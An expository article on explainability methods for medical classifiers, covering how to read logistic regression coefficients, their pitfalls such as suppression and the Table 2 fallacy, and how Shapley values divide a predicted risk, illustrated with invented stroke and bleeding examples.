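# Explaining Medical Classifiers with Logistic Coefficients, Shapley Values, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Activation Maximisation

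## What an attribution says about a clinical prediction

A clinical classifier is a model that turns a patient's data into a score or a probability for a class such as "disease" or "poor outcome". Some classifiers are formulas short enough for a doctor to work out on paper. Others, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, use thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and nobody can see by inspection how a patient's data led to a prediction. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make such predictions understandable. Four of its techniques recur in medicine. Logistic regression coefficients are far older than the field and are part of the model itself. Shapley values, which go back to a 1953 paper on game theory, divide a prediction among the items of a patient's data. Deep Taylor decomposition traces a neural network's output back to its inputs,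 and activation maximisation searches for the input that maximises a network's output.

In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) group the reasons doctors and developers want explanations into three: to check properties of a model that accuracy figures miss, to manage the social side of a decision (a clinician has to justify it to colleagues and patients), and to learn something new. They also warn that an explanation cannot guarantee that a model has the properties its users want. How useful an explanation is depends on what the person asking for it wants to know.

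### Four meanings of "why"

An invented patient, a woman of 78 with diabetes, arrives at hospital with a stroke caused by a blocked artery. She scores 9 on the NIHSS, a bedside scale on which higher numbers mean a more severe stroke. A classifier gives her a 60% probability of a poor outcome, meaning that three months later she will need at least some help in daily life or will have died. The average for comparable patients is 28%. Explanation software divides the difference of 32 percentage points: stroke severity adds 19, age adds 9, diabetes adds 5, and everything else together subtracts 1. Each input to the classifier is called a feature, and the list of numbers, one for each feature, is called an attribution.

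The setting comes from *Opening the black box of artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (2020), in which Zihni, Madai and colleagues predicted this outcome for 314 patients in Berlin, 88 of whom did poorly. The woman and her numbers are made up.

An attribution bears directly only on what the classifier computed from the patient's data. When the patient's daughter asks why her mother's risk is so high, she may want to know this, or she may be asking what is making her mother ill, whether the 60% estimate is right, or what anyone can do about it.

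The easiest mistake in reading an attribution is to treat it as evidence of a cause. The classifier may add five points for diabetes because diabetes harms recovery, or because the diabetic patients in its training data were frailer in ways that nobody recorded, and the attribution could look the same in both cases. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that most attribution methods compute associations, which can be read as causal effects only under assumptions about the origin of the data that researchers rarely state. The sign of an attribution can also mislead. *cc-Shapley* (2026) discusses an example in which a carbohydrate-rich breakfast receives a negative attribution, which could be misread as a sign that the breakfast is protective. The likelier explanation is suppression, in which a feature helps the model correct another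 measurement, much as a doctor who knows about a recent meal discounts a high blood sugar. Deciding between these explanations requires causal knowledge that the attribution doesn't provide.

Researchers who use these methods often acknowledge that an attribution does not establish a cause. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding deep in the brain, applied SHAP, the family of methods and software that computes or approximates Shapley values for model predictions. Its methods section states that SHAP does not infer causality, but the section's heading, "SHAP and causal inference analysis", could give a hurried reader the opposite impression. *To explain or not to explain* describes the same risk for clinicians, who may mistake a plausible association for a cause.

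The contributions can't show whether a predicted risk of 60% is right, because the method makes them add up to whatever the classifier puts out, whether 60% or 20%. Checking the prediction requires patient outcomes. A common measure of a classifier's performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the classifier gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who did poorly than to a randomly chosen patient who did well, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The Berlin classifiers reached 0.81 to 0.83. But the AUC doesn't show whether the predicted risks themselves are accurate, since halving every risk would leave the ranking unchanged. That requires counting how many patients with a predicted risk near 60% went on to do poorly. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical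 decision support systems*, hold that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient and that causal explanation matters mainly for the care of future patients. Other philosophers and physicians dispute this position.

Of the 33 points that raise the woman's risk, 28 come from her age and a previous stroke, which her doctors cannot change. They can treat her diabetes, but its five points do not estimate how much treatment would help. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* notes that in pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, an attribution may show that blood pressure and a placental protein drive a predicted risk without proving that changing either would change the outcome. According to *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), an explanation for auditing a model has to follow the model as closely as possible,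 whereas a recommendation has to follow the process in the world, including dependencies between variables that the model does not contain. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) argue in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that attribution may suffice for communicating a risk, but a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs an explanation in terms of mechanisms, or of what would happen otherwise.

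Knowing what the model computed is still useful. Suppose a nurse typed 19 for the stroke score instead of 9. A very large contribution from stroke severity would prompt a careful doctor to check the record. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates contesting a past prediction from justifying the use of a model and from advising people on how to get a different result. An attribution is obviously useful for contesting a prediction in this way.

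An attribution gives a narrow account of a prediction, because it divides one output among the features without describing how that output would change if a feature changed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a doctor who reads SHAP values from a heart disease model. A 43-year-old patient has a value of −0.22 for age, while 53-year-old patients have values near zero, so the doctor concludes that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older. That conclusion may be wrong. In one of their plots, the SHAP values for age rise with age across patients, but the prediction for this patient falls when only his age is increased, because changing age can also change the attributions of the other features.

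### Scale, scope and reference

The 19, 9 and 5 points above are on the probability scale. Logistic regression adds up its features' contributions on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A risk of 60% means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and log-odds of about 0.41. The same change in log-odds can change the risk by different amounts. Adding 1 raises a risk of 50% to 73%, but a risk of 90% only to 96%. Readers therefore need to know a contribution's scale to interpret it.

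An explanation is local if it concerns one patient's prediction and global if it concerns the model as a whole. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, van der Velden, Kuijf and colleagues (2021) give the example of blood pressure, which may raise the predicted risk of a cardiac event across a whole dataset (global) or account for one person's risk (local). Analysts often turn local attributions into a global ranking by averaging their sizes over all patients. A rare clotting disorder can dominate one patient's prediction but hardly register in that average.

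Every attribution also compares the patient with a reference. Suppose a logistic classifier adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each year of age. The woman's age of 78 contributes +0.30 against a reference age of 72, but −0.35 against a reference age of 85, perhaps typical of a geriatric ward. Both numbers are correct, and her data and predicted risk are the same in each case. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices of reference, including an input of all zeros, the population mean and a sample of training patients, and argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions.

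For an image, the features are pixels, or voxels in a three-dimensional scan, and the attribution is a heat map, a coloured layer over the image with one value for each pixel or voxel. If a classifier labels a brain scan "tumour", the heat map might highlight the tumour. The network then appears to have located the tumour, and this impression makes heat maps both attractive and risky.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

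An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it matches what an expert expects to see. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws this distinction for systems that process language, and it applies to medicine with little adjustment. For example, a network might detect pneumonia on chest X-rays by recognising a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its films. A heat map highlighting the lungs would seem plausible to a radiologist but would be unfaithful. One highlighting the corner would be very useful to the developers despite looking implausible, because it would reveal that the network relies on the marker.

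Asking experts whether an explanation looks right does not test whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if the experts knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Scoring a heat map by its overlap with a radiologist's outline of the disease does not test faithfulness either, because the outline marks what the model should have used.

Even if an explanation helps people make better decisions, it may not reflect how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their performance improves, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached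 any answer. In a medical version, heat maps would fall on anatomy when the diagnosis is right and on empty background when it is wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests of faithfulness then in use each relied on one of three assumptions. The first is that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way and should receive the same explanations. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and independently of one another, so that erasing the top-ranked features should change the output. All three are open to argument (two classifiers can surely agree on every patient in a dataset and compute their answers differently), and the tests are better at detecting an unfaithful explanation than at confirming a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that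 perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and that researchers should instead measure how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. This seems the sensible standard for a hospital, because a method might be faithful enough for typical stroke patients but unreliable for unusual ones.

### Four techniques under one label

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fitted coefficient, adds the products to a constant, and converts the sum from log-odds to a probability. It suits tables with a manageable number of distinct features. An image or a heart tracing must first be reduced to such features.

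A Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution to the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. It applies to any classifier but suits tabular data best. Images and time series have thousands of inputs, which produce too many combinations to evaluate, so the inputs have to be grouped or the values approximated.

Deep Taylor decomposition, described in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), divides a neural network's output among its inputs. It works back from the output one layer at a time, using a simple approximation at each neuron, until every input has a share. It usually produces a heat map, but it works on any data that a suitable network accepts, including tables and time series, where each moment of a recording receives a share.

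Activation maximisation adjusts an input step by step to increase a chosen output of the network, usually with a penalty that keeps the input from becoming too unrealistic. The result is easiest to judge when it is an image. It is an imaginary patient if the network takes tabular data, and an imaginary recording if the network takes a time series.

Shapley values and deep Taylor decomposition are post-hoc attributions, meaning they divide credit for a prediction after training, using a model that was not built to supply that division. People often apply the term to logistic coefficients and activation maximisation too, but it fits them badly, because logistic coefficients are already part of the trained model and activation maximisation finds an input that strongly activates a chosen unit instead of dividing credit.

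Logistic coefficients are the model's own parameters, not post hoc explanations. Accordingly, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) class logistic regression as intrinsically interpretable in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, and Sarpong and Commey leave linear models out of their survey. A coefficient becomes an attribution for a patient only when the analyst chooses a reference value and multiplies the coefficient by the patient's difference from it, as with the 0.05 per year above. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that claims of being "inherently interpretable" need checking, and some models described that way have failed the check. Logistic regression passes in a limited sense, since anyone with the coefficients and the patient's data can recompute the prediction exactly.

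Activation maximisation is post hoc, but it generates an input that may not resemble any patient, and it does not attribute any share of the 60% to a patient's age or any other feature. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) reserve the word "interpretation" for such a prototype of a class and "explanation" for the features that contributed to one decision. They also consider constraining the search to stay close to a real case. As the constraint tightens, the result approaches that case and becomes less informative. They argue that it then makes more sense to ask which features of the case made it typical of the class, a question that an attribution answers.

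### What could show that a technique is reliable

Five kinds of evidence can help people decide whether to rely on these techniques. A mathematical proof can show what a technique guarantees for every model that meets its assumptions, such as that the contributions add up to the prediction. A comparison on the same patients, like the one Zihni and colleagues made with coefficients, Shapley values and deep Taylor decomposition, can show whether a feature keeps its rank when the model and the technique change, although results that agree may share an error. A case study can show that an explanation exposed a fault in a particular model, but not how many faults it would miss. If researchers construct the data or the model so that they know which features matter, they can establish directly whether an explanation is faithful, but only in that constructed setting. An experiment with clinicians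 can show whether they decide better with an explanation than without one, but they might do so even if the explanation were unfaithful, as the example of the random punctuation marks shows.

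## What logistic regression coefficients show, and when they mislead

Logistic regression turns a patient's features x1, x2 and so on into a risk p with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + bnxn)))

Each feature has one coefficient b, and the constant b0 sets the risk of a patient whose features are all zero. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the outcomes in the training data as probable as possible. Rearranging the formula gives the odds:

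p / (1 − p) = exp(b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + bnxn)

If one feature xi increases by one unit and the others stay fixed, the sum in the brackets grows by bi, which multiplies the odds by exp(bi). This factor is the feature's odds ratio, and it is the same for every patient.

A hypothetical model of poor outcome after a stroke has a coefficient of 0.05 for each year of age and 0.20 for each point of stroke severity on the NIHSS. One more year of age multiplies the odds of a poor outcome by exp(0.05), or about 1.05, and ten more years multiply them by about 1.65. One more point of severity multiplies them by about 1.22.

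### The same odds ratio, different changes in risk

The same odds ratio changes a patient's risk by different amounts depending on the starting risk. Doubling the odds raises a risk of 1% to about 2%, 20% to 33%, and 50% to 67%. For rare outcomes, "twice the odds" is nearly "twice the risk", which is probably why people confuse the two, but at a risk of 50%, doubling the odds raises the risk by only a third. A small increase in xi changes the risk by about bi × p(1 − p) per unit. In the invented model, a year of age adds 1.25 percentage points for a patient at 50% and 0.1 of a point for a patient at 2%.

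Specialists can misread the log-odds scale too. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a patient whose cancer drugs and related medicines add more than 1.5 to the log-odds of returning to hospital within 30 days. They write that this triples the odds, but adding 1.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by exp(1.5), or about 4.5.

Odds ratios also depend on which other features are in the model, even when those features are unrelated to the one of interest. Suppose an infection raises the risk from 10% to 50% after a mild stroke and from 50% to 90% after a severe one. The odds ratio is 9 in both groups. If half the patients have mild strokes and infection is equally common in both groups, the average risk is 30% without infection and 70% with it, so a model that leaves out severity gives an odds ratio of 5.4. Both figures are correct, but a reader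 who finds 9 in one published model and 5.4 in another could mistake the difference for a disagreement about infection, when the models only include different features.

### Which feature matters most?

In the invented model, severity has a larger coefficient (0.20) than age in years (0.05), but this ranking depends on the units. If the analyst recorded age in decades, its coefficient would be 0.50, larger than severity's, and every prediction would stay the same.

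The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients differ on it. With standard deviations of 15 years for age and 3 points for severity, the standardised coefficients are 0.75 and 0.60, so age ranks first. In the Berlin stroke study, Zihni and colleagues rescaled the features before fitting, which has the same effect.

Standardising makes the coefficients depend on the mix of patients. In a hospital that receives both very mild and very severe strokes, the standard deviation of severity might be 6 points. Severity would then have a standardised coefficient of 1.20, again the largest, although the formula is unchanged. Standardising also shrinks the coefficients of rare conditions. A disorder that multiplies the odds by 7.4 has a coefficient of 2, but if 1% of patients have it, its standard deviation is about 0.1 and its standardised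 coefficient is only 0.2.

The ranking of features by standardised coefficient also does not carry over to individuals. Age has the larger standardised coefficient, but it adds only 0.30 to the log-odds of the invented woman of 78 with a severity score of 9, compared with a reference patient of 72 with a score of 3. Severity adds 1.20.

*COVID-19 Prognostic Models* (Al-Hindawi, Abdulaal and colleagues, 2021) therefore oversimplifies when it claims, in a defence of classical statistics, "the bigger the coefficients the more important that variable". Coefficients can also mislead when a feature's effect is not a straight line. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues analysed, risk was somewhat raised at low body temperatures, low in the middle and much higher above 40.5°C, but a single coefficient gives one slope for the whole range. Medical experts on an earlier study of the same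 data dealt with this by dividing continuous features into ranges (ten for age), each with its own coefficient.

### Correlated features and penalties

When two features carry nearly the same information, logistic regression can estimate their combined contribution far more reliably than each feature's share of it. Suppose a dataset has two almost identical blood pressure measurements on the same scale. Coefficients of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 1.6 and −1.0 would all give nearly the same predictions. A slightly different sample of patients could change which pair the model fits, and a reader who saw only the last pair might conclude that a high value on the second measurement protects patients.

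The variance inflation factor measures this problem, which statisticians call collinearity. For feature i it is

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the feature's variance that a linear regression on the other features can explain. If the others explain 90% of it, the factor is 10. In ordinary linear regression the variance of the coefficient is then ten times what it would be with unrelated features, and its standard error about 3.2 times. For logistic regression this is an approximation. Zihni and colleagues found factors between 1.15 and 1.91 for their seven features, called the collinearity negligible, and took this as sufficient grounds for ranking features by their coefficients.

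Penalties make the fit more stable. The lasso subtracts α × (|b1| + |b2| + …) from the quantity that fitting maximises, so a larger coefficient is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty grows at the same rate however small the coefficient is, so a feature that improves the fit at a lower rate than α gets a coefficient of exactly zero. The elastic net adds a second penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. This penalty barely grows near zero, so on its own it shrinks coefficients without removing them.

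The lasso penalty is the same whether the two blood pressure measurements have coefficients of 0.6 and 0 or 0.3 and 0.3, because the absolute values add up to 0.6 either way. When the measurements are near-duplicates, small accidents of the sample decide which one keeps a nonzero coefficient. The elastic net also penalises the squared coefficients, which add up to 0.36 for the first pair and 0.18 for the second, so it tends to spread the weight across both measurements. A lasso coefficient of zero doesn't show that a feature is unrelated to the outcome, because the feature may just be closely correlated with another one in the table. Penalised coefficients are also deliberately shrunk towards zero, so their exponentials understate the odds ratios, and the penalty depends on the features' units unless the analyst standardises them first.

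### A large coefficient for an unrelated feature

Suppose a sensor records a sign of disease mixed with noise, and a second sensor records only the noise:

x1 = disease + noise
x2 = noise

Subtracting x2 from x1 recovers the disease signal exactly, so the best linear classifier gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of −1 (or any multiple of that pair). x2 is unrelated to the disease, but including it removes the noise from x1, so x2 is a suppressor, like the carbohydrate-rich breakfast. The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where the noise might be a heartbeat that contaminates a recording of brain activity.

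The unrelated feature can even receive the larger weight. In another of their examples, the averages of two groups differ on only one of two channels. That channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the group, and the uninformative channel has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination raises the correlation to 0.92, and it gives the uninformative channel a positive weight, twice that of the informative one.

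Checking for collinearity might not reveal this problem. If the disease signal and the noise vary equally, x1 explains half the variance of x2, and the variance inflation factor is 2, barely above the highest value in the Berlin data. A low factor indicates that the coefficients are stable, as the −1 in this example is.

Penalties help only in part. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which they knew which channels carried the signal, and compared the fitted weights of logistic regression with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with the lasso penalty and 0.76 with a squared penalty. In the example they display, all the fits put large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only a distracting signal. (They made the distractor six times as large a part of the data as the signal, so the simulation shows what can happen and says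 little about how often it does.)

Their remedy is a short calculation. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features gives, up to a constant, the covariance of each feature with the model's score. If disease and noise are independent and each has variance 1, the calculation for the two sensors is

| | Variance or covariance with x1 | Variance or covariance with x2 | Weight | Covariance with the score |
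|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 |

The unrelated sensor drops out. In the simulation, patterns computed in this way correlated with the truth at 0.96 or better.

The original weights were faithful to the classifier, which does use x2, and deleting that sensor would ruin its predictions. An engineer who maintains the device therefore needs the weight of −1, while a doctor who wants to know where the disease shows up needs the 0.

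A feature that has no association with the outcome may also still be important. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives an example in which 50% of treated and 50% of untreated patients die, so treatment and death look unrelated until sex is added to the regression. If sex influences both who receives treatment and who dies, the adjusted coefficient is the better guide to the treatment's effect. Statistically, this is suppression, as in the case of the noisy sensor, and only knowledge of how the data arose can distinguish the two.

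### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers usually describe their patients in Table 1 and list adjusted coefficients or odds ratios in Table 2. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) point out that this layout makes it easy to interpret every row the same way, typically as the full causal effect of that variable.

Their example is a logistic model of the effect of HIV infection on the risk of stroke, adjusted for smoking and age because both may influence HIV infection as well as stroke. If there is no other confounding, the HIV coefficient is a total effect, which includes every route from infection to stroke. The smoking coefficient is not a total effect, because smoking may act on stroke partly by making HIV infection more likely, and the model excludes that route by holding HIV status fixed. The age coefficient likewise leaves out any effect of age that passes through smoking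 or HIV.

The problem gets worse if an unmeasured factor, U, affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still sound, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks U's only connection with HIV. But the smoking coefficient now mixes the effect of smoking with that of U. The age coefficient is also biased, because age and U both influence smoking. Among people who smoke the same amount, age and U become related even if they were unrelated to begin with, and the age coefficient therefore includes some of U's effect on stroke.

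The size of this problem varies in practice. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* examined 2,963,888 births in California, using a related type of regression built to estimate the effect of pre-eclampsia on premature birth. The estimate for a previous premature birth rose by 10% when the analysts modelled it as a total effect. The risk ratio for alcohol abuse fell by 23% once they adjusted for drug abuse, and the estimate for the mother's education hardly changed. These errors are modest and come from one dataset, but readers could not have told from the original table which estimates were close to the total effects.

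Epidemiologists advise fitting a separate model for each causal question, or reporting only the coefficient that the model was built to estimate. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, says that the coefficients of adjustment variables are not worth reporting. A clinical classifier's coefficients are harder to interpret causally than the HIV model's, because developers usually choose a classifier's features for their predictive value, with no main exposure in mind. In that case, none of the coefficients has a causal interpretation by default. Al-Hindawi and colleagues say that regression "can provide causality", but they base the claim on causal diagrams, whose assumptions come from outside the regression.

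### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s a large American project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, though on another the gap was only about 0.02. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

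Caruana and colleagues give asthma as the reason. A system that learned readable if-then rules produced one according to which patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But a classifier that treats asthma as a sign of low risk would recommend sending these patients home, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

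Logistic regression had the same fault, in the form of a negative coefficient for asthma. The developers could correct it by setting the coefficient to zero or making it positive. They could have repaired the neural network too, for example by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they worried that the network might contain other dangerous patterns they could not find.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, using a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. This model still adds up contributions on the log-odds scale, but it replaces each straight line with a curve that a doctor can inspect, and adds a few terms for pairs of features. The asthma pattern reappeared. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that earlier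 and more aggressive care explained these patterns too, but did not test this. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule learner used then had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

This is the best-known argument for readable models in medicine. Because the wrong sign was in plain view, a person with clinical knowledge could object to it and remove it by changing one number. But people sometimes overstate what the readable parameters did. Explaining the negative sign took knowledge of how hospitals treated asthma. The right value was still unknown, since the data hold few cases of what happens to asthmatic patients who go without intensive care, and a coefficient of zero just treats asthma as harmless. Researchers on the 1990s project also had a logistic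 regression, presumably with coefficients for lung disease and chest pain, and still missed those two patterns. Coefficients help only if someone reads them, and a reader is likely to catch the surprising ones but would probably miss one that is badly wrong in the expected direction.

Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and refitting the model changes the remaining terms, because the features are correlated. Wheezing was also among the 46 features, so if asthma were deleted, the refitted model could assign wheezing some of the false protective effect it had assigned to asthma.

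### The case for models that are interpretable by design

Difficulties like these lead the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin to argue that people who make high-stakes decisions should prefer inherently interpretable models to post hoc explanations of opaque ones. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) summarises her reasoning, which is that such an explanation is always approximate and may not reflect how the model actually reasons. For example, some explanations imitate the opaque model with a simpler one. If the imitation agreed with the original for every patient, the hospital could use it instead. If it disagrees for some patients, it misrepresents the original for those patients, and a doctor may not know which ones they are. Logistic regression avoids this problem because it can be interpreted without a second model.

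Whether the argument is practical depends on how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. On tables of clinical data the answer is often very little. In the Berlin study, logistic regression ranked patients as well as a neural network did. Caruana and colleagues tested five methods on pneumonia and on hospital readmission:

| Method | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
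| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model with pairs comes first on one task and practically ties for first on the other, while logistic regression comes last on both. For pneumonia, logistic regression used medical experts' ranges for continuous features. When the researchers gave the model with pairs the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which suggests that some of its lead came from modelling those features in finer detail. Al-Hindawi and colleagues cite a review that found machine learning did no better on average than logistic regression in comparisons with a low risk of bias. They also cite a study of 703,782 adults in which deep learning, using thousands of features, predicted acute kidney injury better than logistic regression.

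Lotfian Delouee and colleagues found that making a model's rules readable can make them predict less well. They trained a neural network on tables of patient data, extracted rules from its internal representation and translated them into short rules about measurable features. On a heart disease dataset of 303 patients, the internal rules had an average AUC of about 0.98, and the translated ones only 0.72. In five of the six datasets, the translated rules still beat rules derived directly from the raw features, so a network can help to find a readable model even when the translation loses much of what the network learned.

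Size also limits how well a doctor can understand a model. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues has more than 4,000 terms, and they showed only the top six for each of three patients. A doctor can inspect any term, but no doctor will inspect them all, and a list of the largest contributions for one patient is very close to what post hoc methods provide for an opaque model. Models of this kind are mostly not an option for X-rays or brain scans, because a radiologist cannot interpret a coefficient for a single pixel. Rudin's argument is strongest for tables with a few dozen meaningful features, such as the stroke and pneumonia data. A hospital that chooses an opaque classifier for such data should be able to show what it gains.

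## How Shapley values divide a predicted risk among a patient's features

A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has no single coefficient to multiply by a patient's age. Software can still calculate Shapley values for these models because it needs only their predictions. It runs the classifier with different subsets of the patient's data and records how much the prediction changes each time it adds a feature.

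Suppose a classifier predicts the risk of serious bleeding from two features: A is poor kidney function, and B is a drug that the kidneys clear from the blood. The predicted risk is 10% with neither, 20% with A alone, 15% with B alone and 45% with both. For a patient who has both, Shapley values divide the 35-percentage-point increase over the risk with neither. If A is added first, it adds 10 points and B then adds 25. If B is added first, it adds 5 points and A then adds 30. The Shapley value of A is the average of 10 and 30, which is 20 points, and that of B is the average of 25 and 5, which is 15 points, so the two values add up to 35.

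On their own, A adds 10 points and B adds 5, so the other 20 points come from the combination. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half of these 20 points, but a reader can't tell from the final values of 20 and 15 that the combination added anything. A doctor who reads "drug: 15 points" might expect the predicted risk to fall to 30% if the patient stopped taking it, but the classifier would give 20%.

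### The formula and its axioms

For a classifier with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φi = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The term v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in S, so the second bracket is how much adding feature i to S changes the prediction. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, there are two possible sets S, and the first bracket equals one half for each.

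Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper was about players who share the earnings of a joint venture, where v(S) is the amount a group S could earn without the others. He proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the values add up to the difference between v for all the features and v for none. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same value. The null player axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set. Additivity, which rules out other formulas that satisfy the first three axioms, means that a feature's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each game. This lets software explain a collection of trees one tree at a time.

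The proof takes v as given. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, note that Shapley values are unique only once v is fixed, and that each choice of v gives different values. Choosing v includes choosing the scale on which to measure the prediction. A logistic regression without interaction terms has no surplus to split on the log-odds scale, and each feature's value there is its coefficient times the patient's distance from the reference. The same model usually has a surplus on the probability scale.

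### Filling in a missing feature

The other part of the choice is how to fill in the features outside S. This problem doesn't arise in Shapley's original setting, where players can be absent, but a classifier trained on seven features needs a value for each one. To calculate v(S), the software usually tries many replacements for the missing values and averages the predictions. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the two common rules for choosing replacements. The marginal (or interventional) rule draws them from the reference population without regard to the patient's other features. The conditional (or observational) rule draws them only from people who match the patient on the features in S.

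The difference can be large when features are correlated. Suppose a hospital records the same laboratory result twice, as L1 and L2, and the classifier uses only L1. It predicts a risk of 50% if L1 is high and 10% if L1 is low. Half of all patients have a high result, so the average predicted risk is 30%. For a patient with a high result, the Shapley values divide the 20 percentage points between this average and the predicted 50%.

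| Features available | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| L1 | 50% | 50% |
| L2 | 30% | 50% |
| L1 and L2 | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values of L1 and L2 | 20 and 0 points | 10 and 10 points |

Only the third row differs. Under the marginal rule, a high L2 leaves L1 as uncertain as before. Under the conditional rule, a high L2 implies a high L1, so adding L2 first changes the prediction as much as adding L1 first. For the same patient and classifier, the credit is therefore split 100/0 between L1 and L2 under the marginal rule and 50/50 under the conditional rule.

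The marginal values match what the classifier computes. Its predictions fail if the machine that supplies L1 breaks down, but don't change if the L2 machine does. A second classifier that used only L2 would give every real patient the same prediction as the first, but its marginal values would be 0 for L1 and 20 for L2. Its conditional values would again be 10 and 10, so a developer couldn't use them to work out which machine each classifier depends on. Conditional values describe what information each result carries about the prediction.

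The marginal rule creates impossible patients. To fill in the third row, the software has to compute a prediction for someone with a high L2 and a low L1. This does no harm here because the classifier ignores L2, but a neural network that used both would have had no such patient in its training data. Its prediction could be arbitrary and would still go into the average. The conditional rule avoids impossible patients but is harder to estimate. Few of the 314 patients in the Berlin stroke study would match a given patient on four or five features at once, so the analyst would need a second model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model would end up in the attribution.

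The marginal rule is probably better for a developer auditing a model. For example, a hospital may want to know whether its classifier uses patients' ethnicity. Even if the classifier never receives ethnicity, the conditional values for it could be well above zero because other features are correlated with it. The marginal values would be zero, which correctly describes the computation but doesn't prove that the model treats ethnic groups alike.

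The Shapley formula allows features to interact in any way, as the kidney example shows. The marginal rule assumes that patients' features are independent of each other, not that their effects on the prediction are. Padmanabhan and colleagues are therefore too loose when they write, in their primer for clinical researchers, that SHAP assumes features contribute independently to predictions.

### Choosing the reference

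In the bleeding example the reference was a person with neither poor kidney function nor the drug. A kidney clinic might instead compare its patient with other patients at the clinic, all of whom have poor kidney function and none of whom take the drug. The starting risk is then 20%, and the drug accounts for the whole 25-point increase to 45%. Poor kidney function adds nothing, because the reference patients have it too. The predicted risk is the same as before, but the ranking of the two features has reversed. Molnar discusses this effect in a 2025 post, with height in the NBA as an example.

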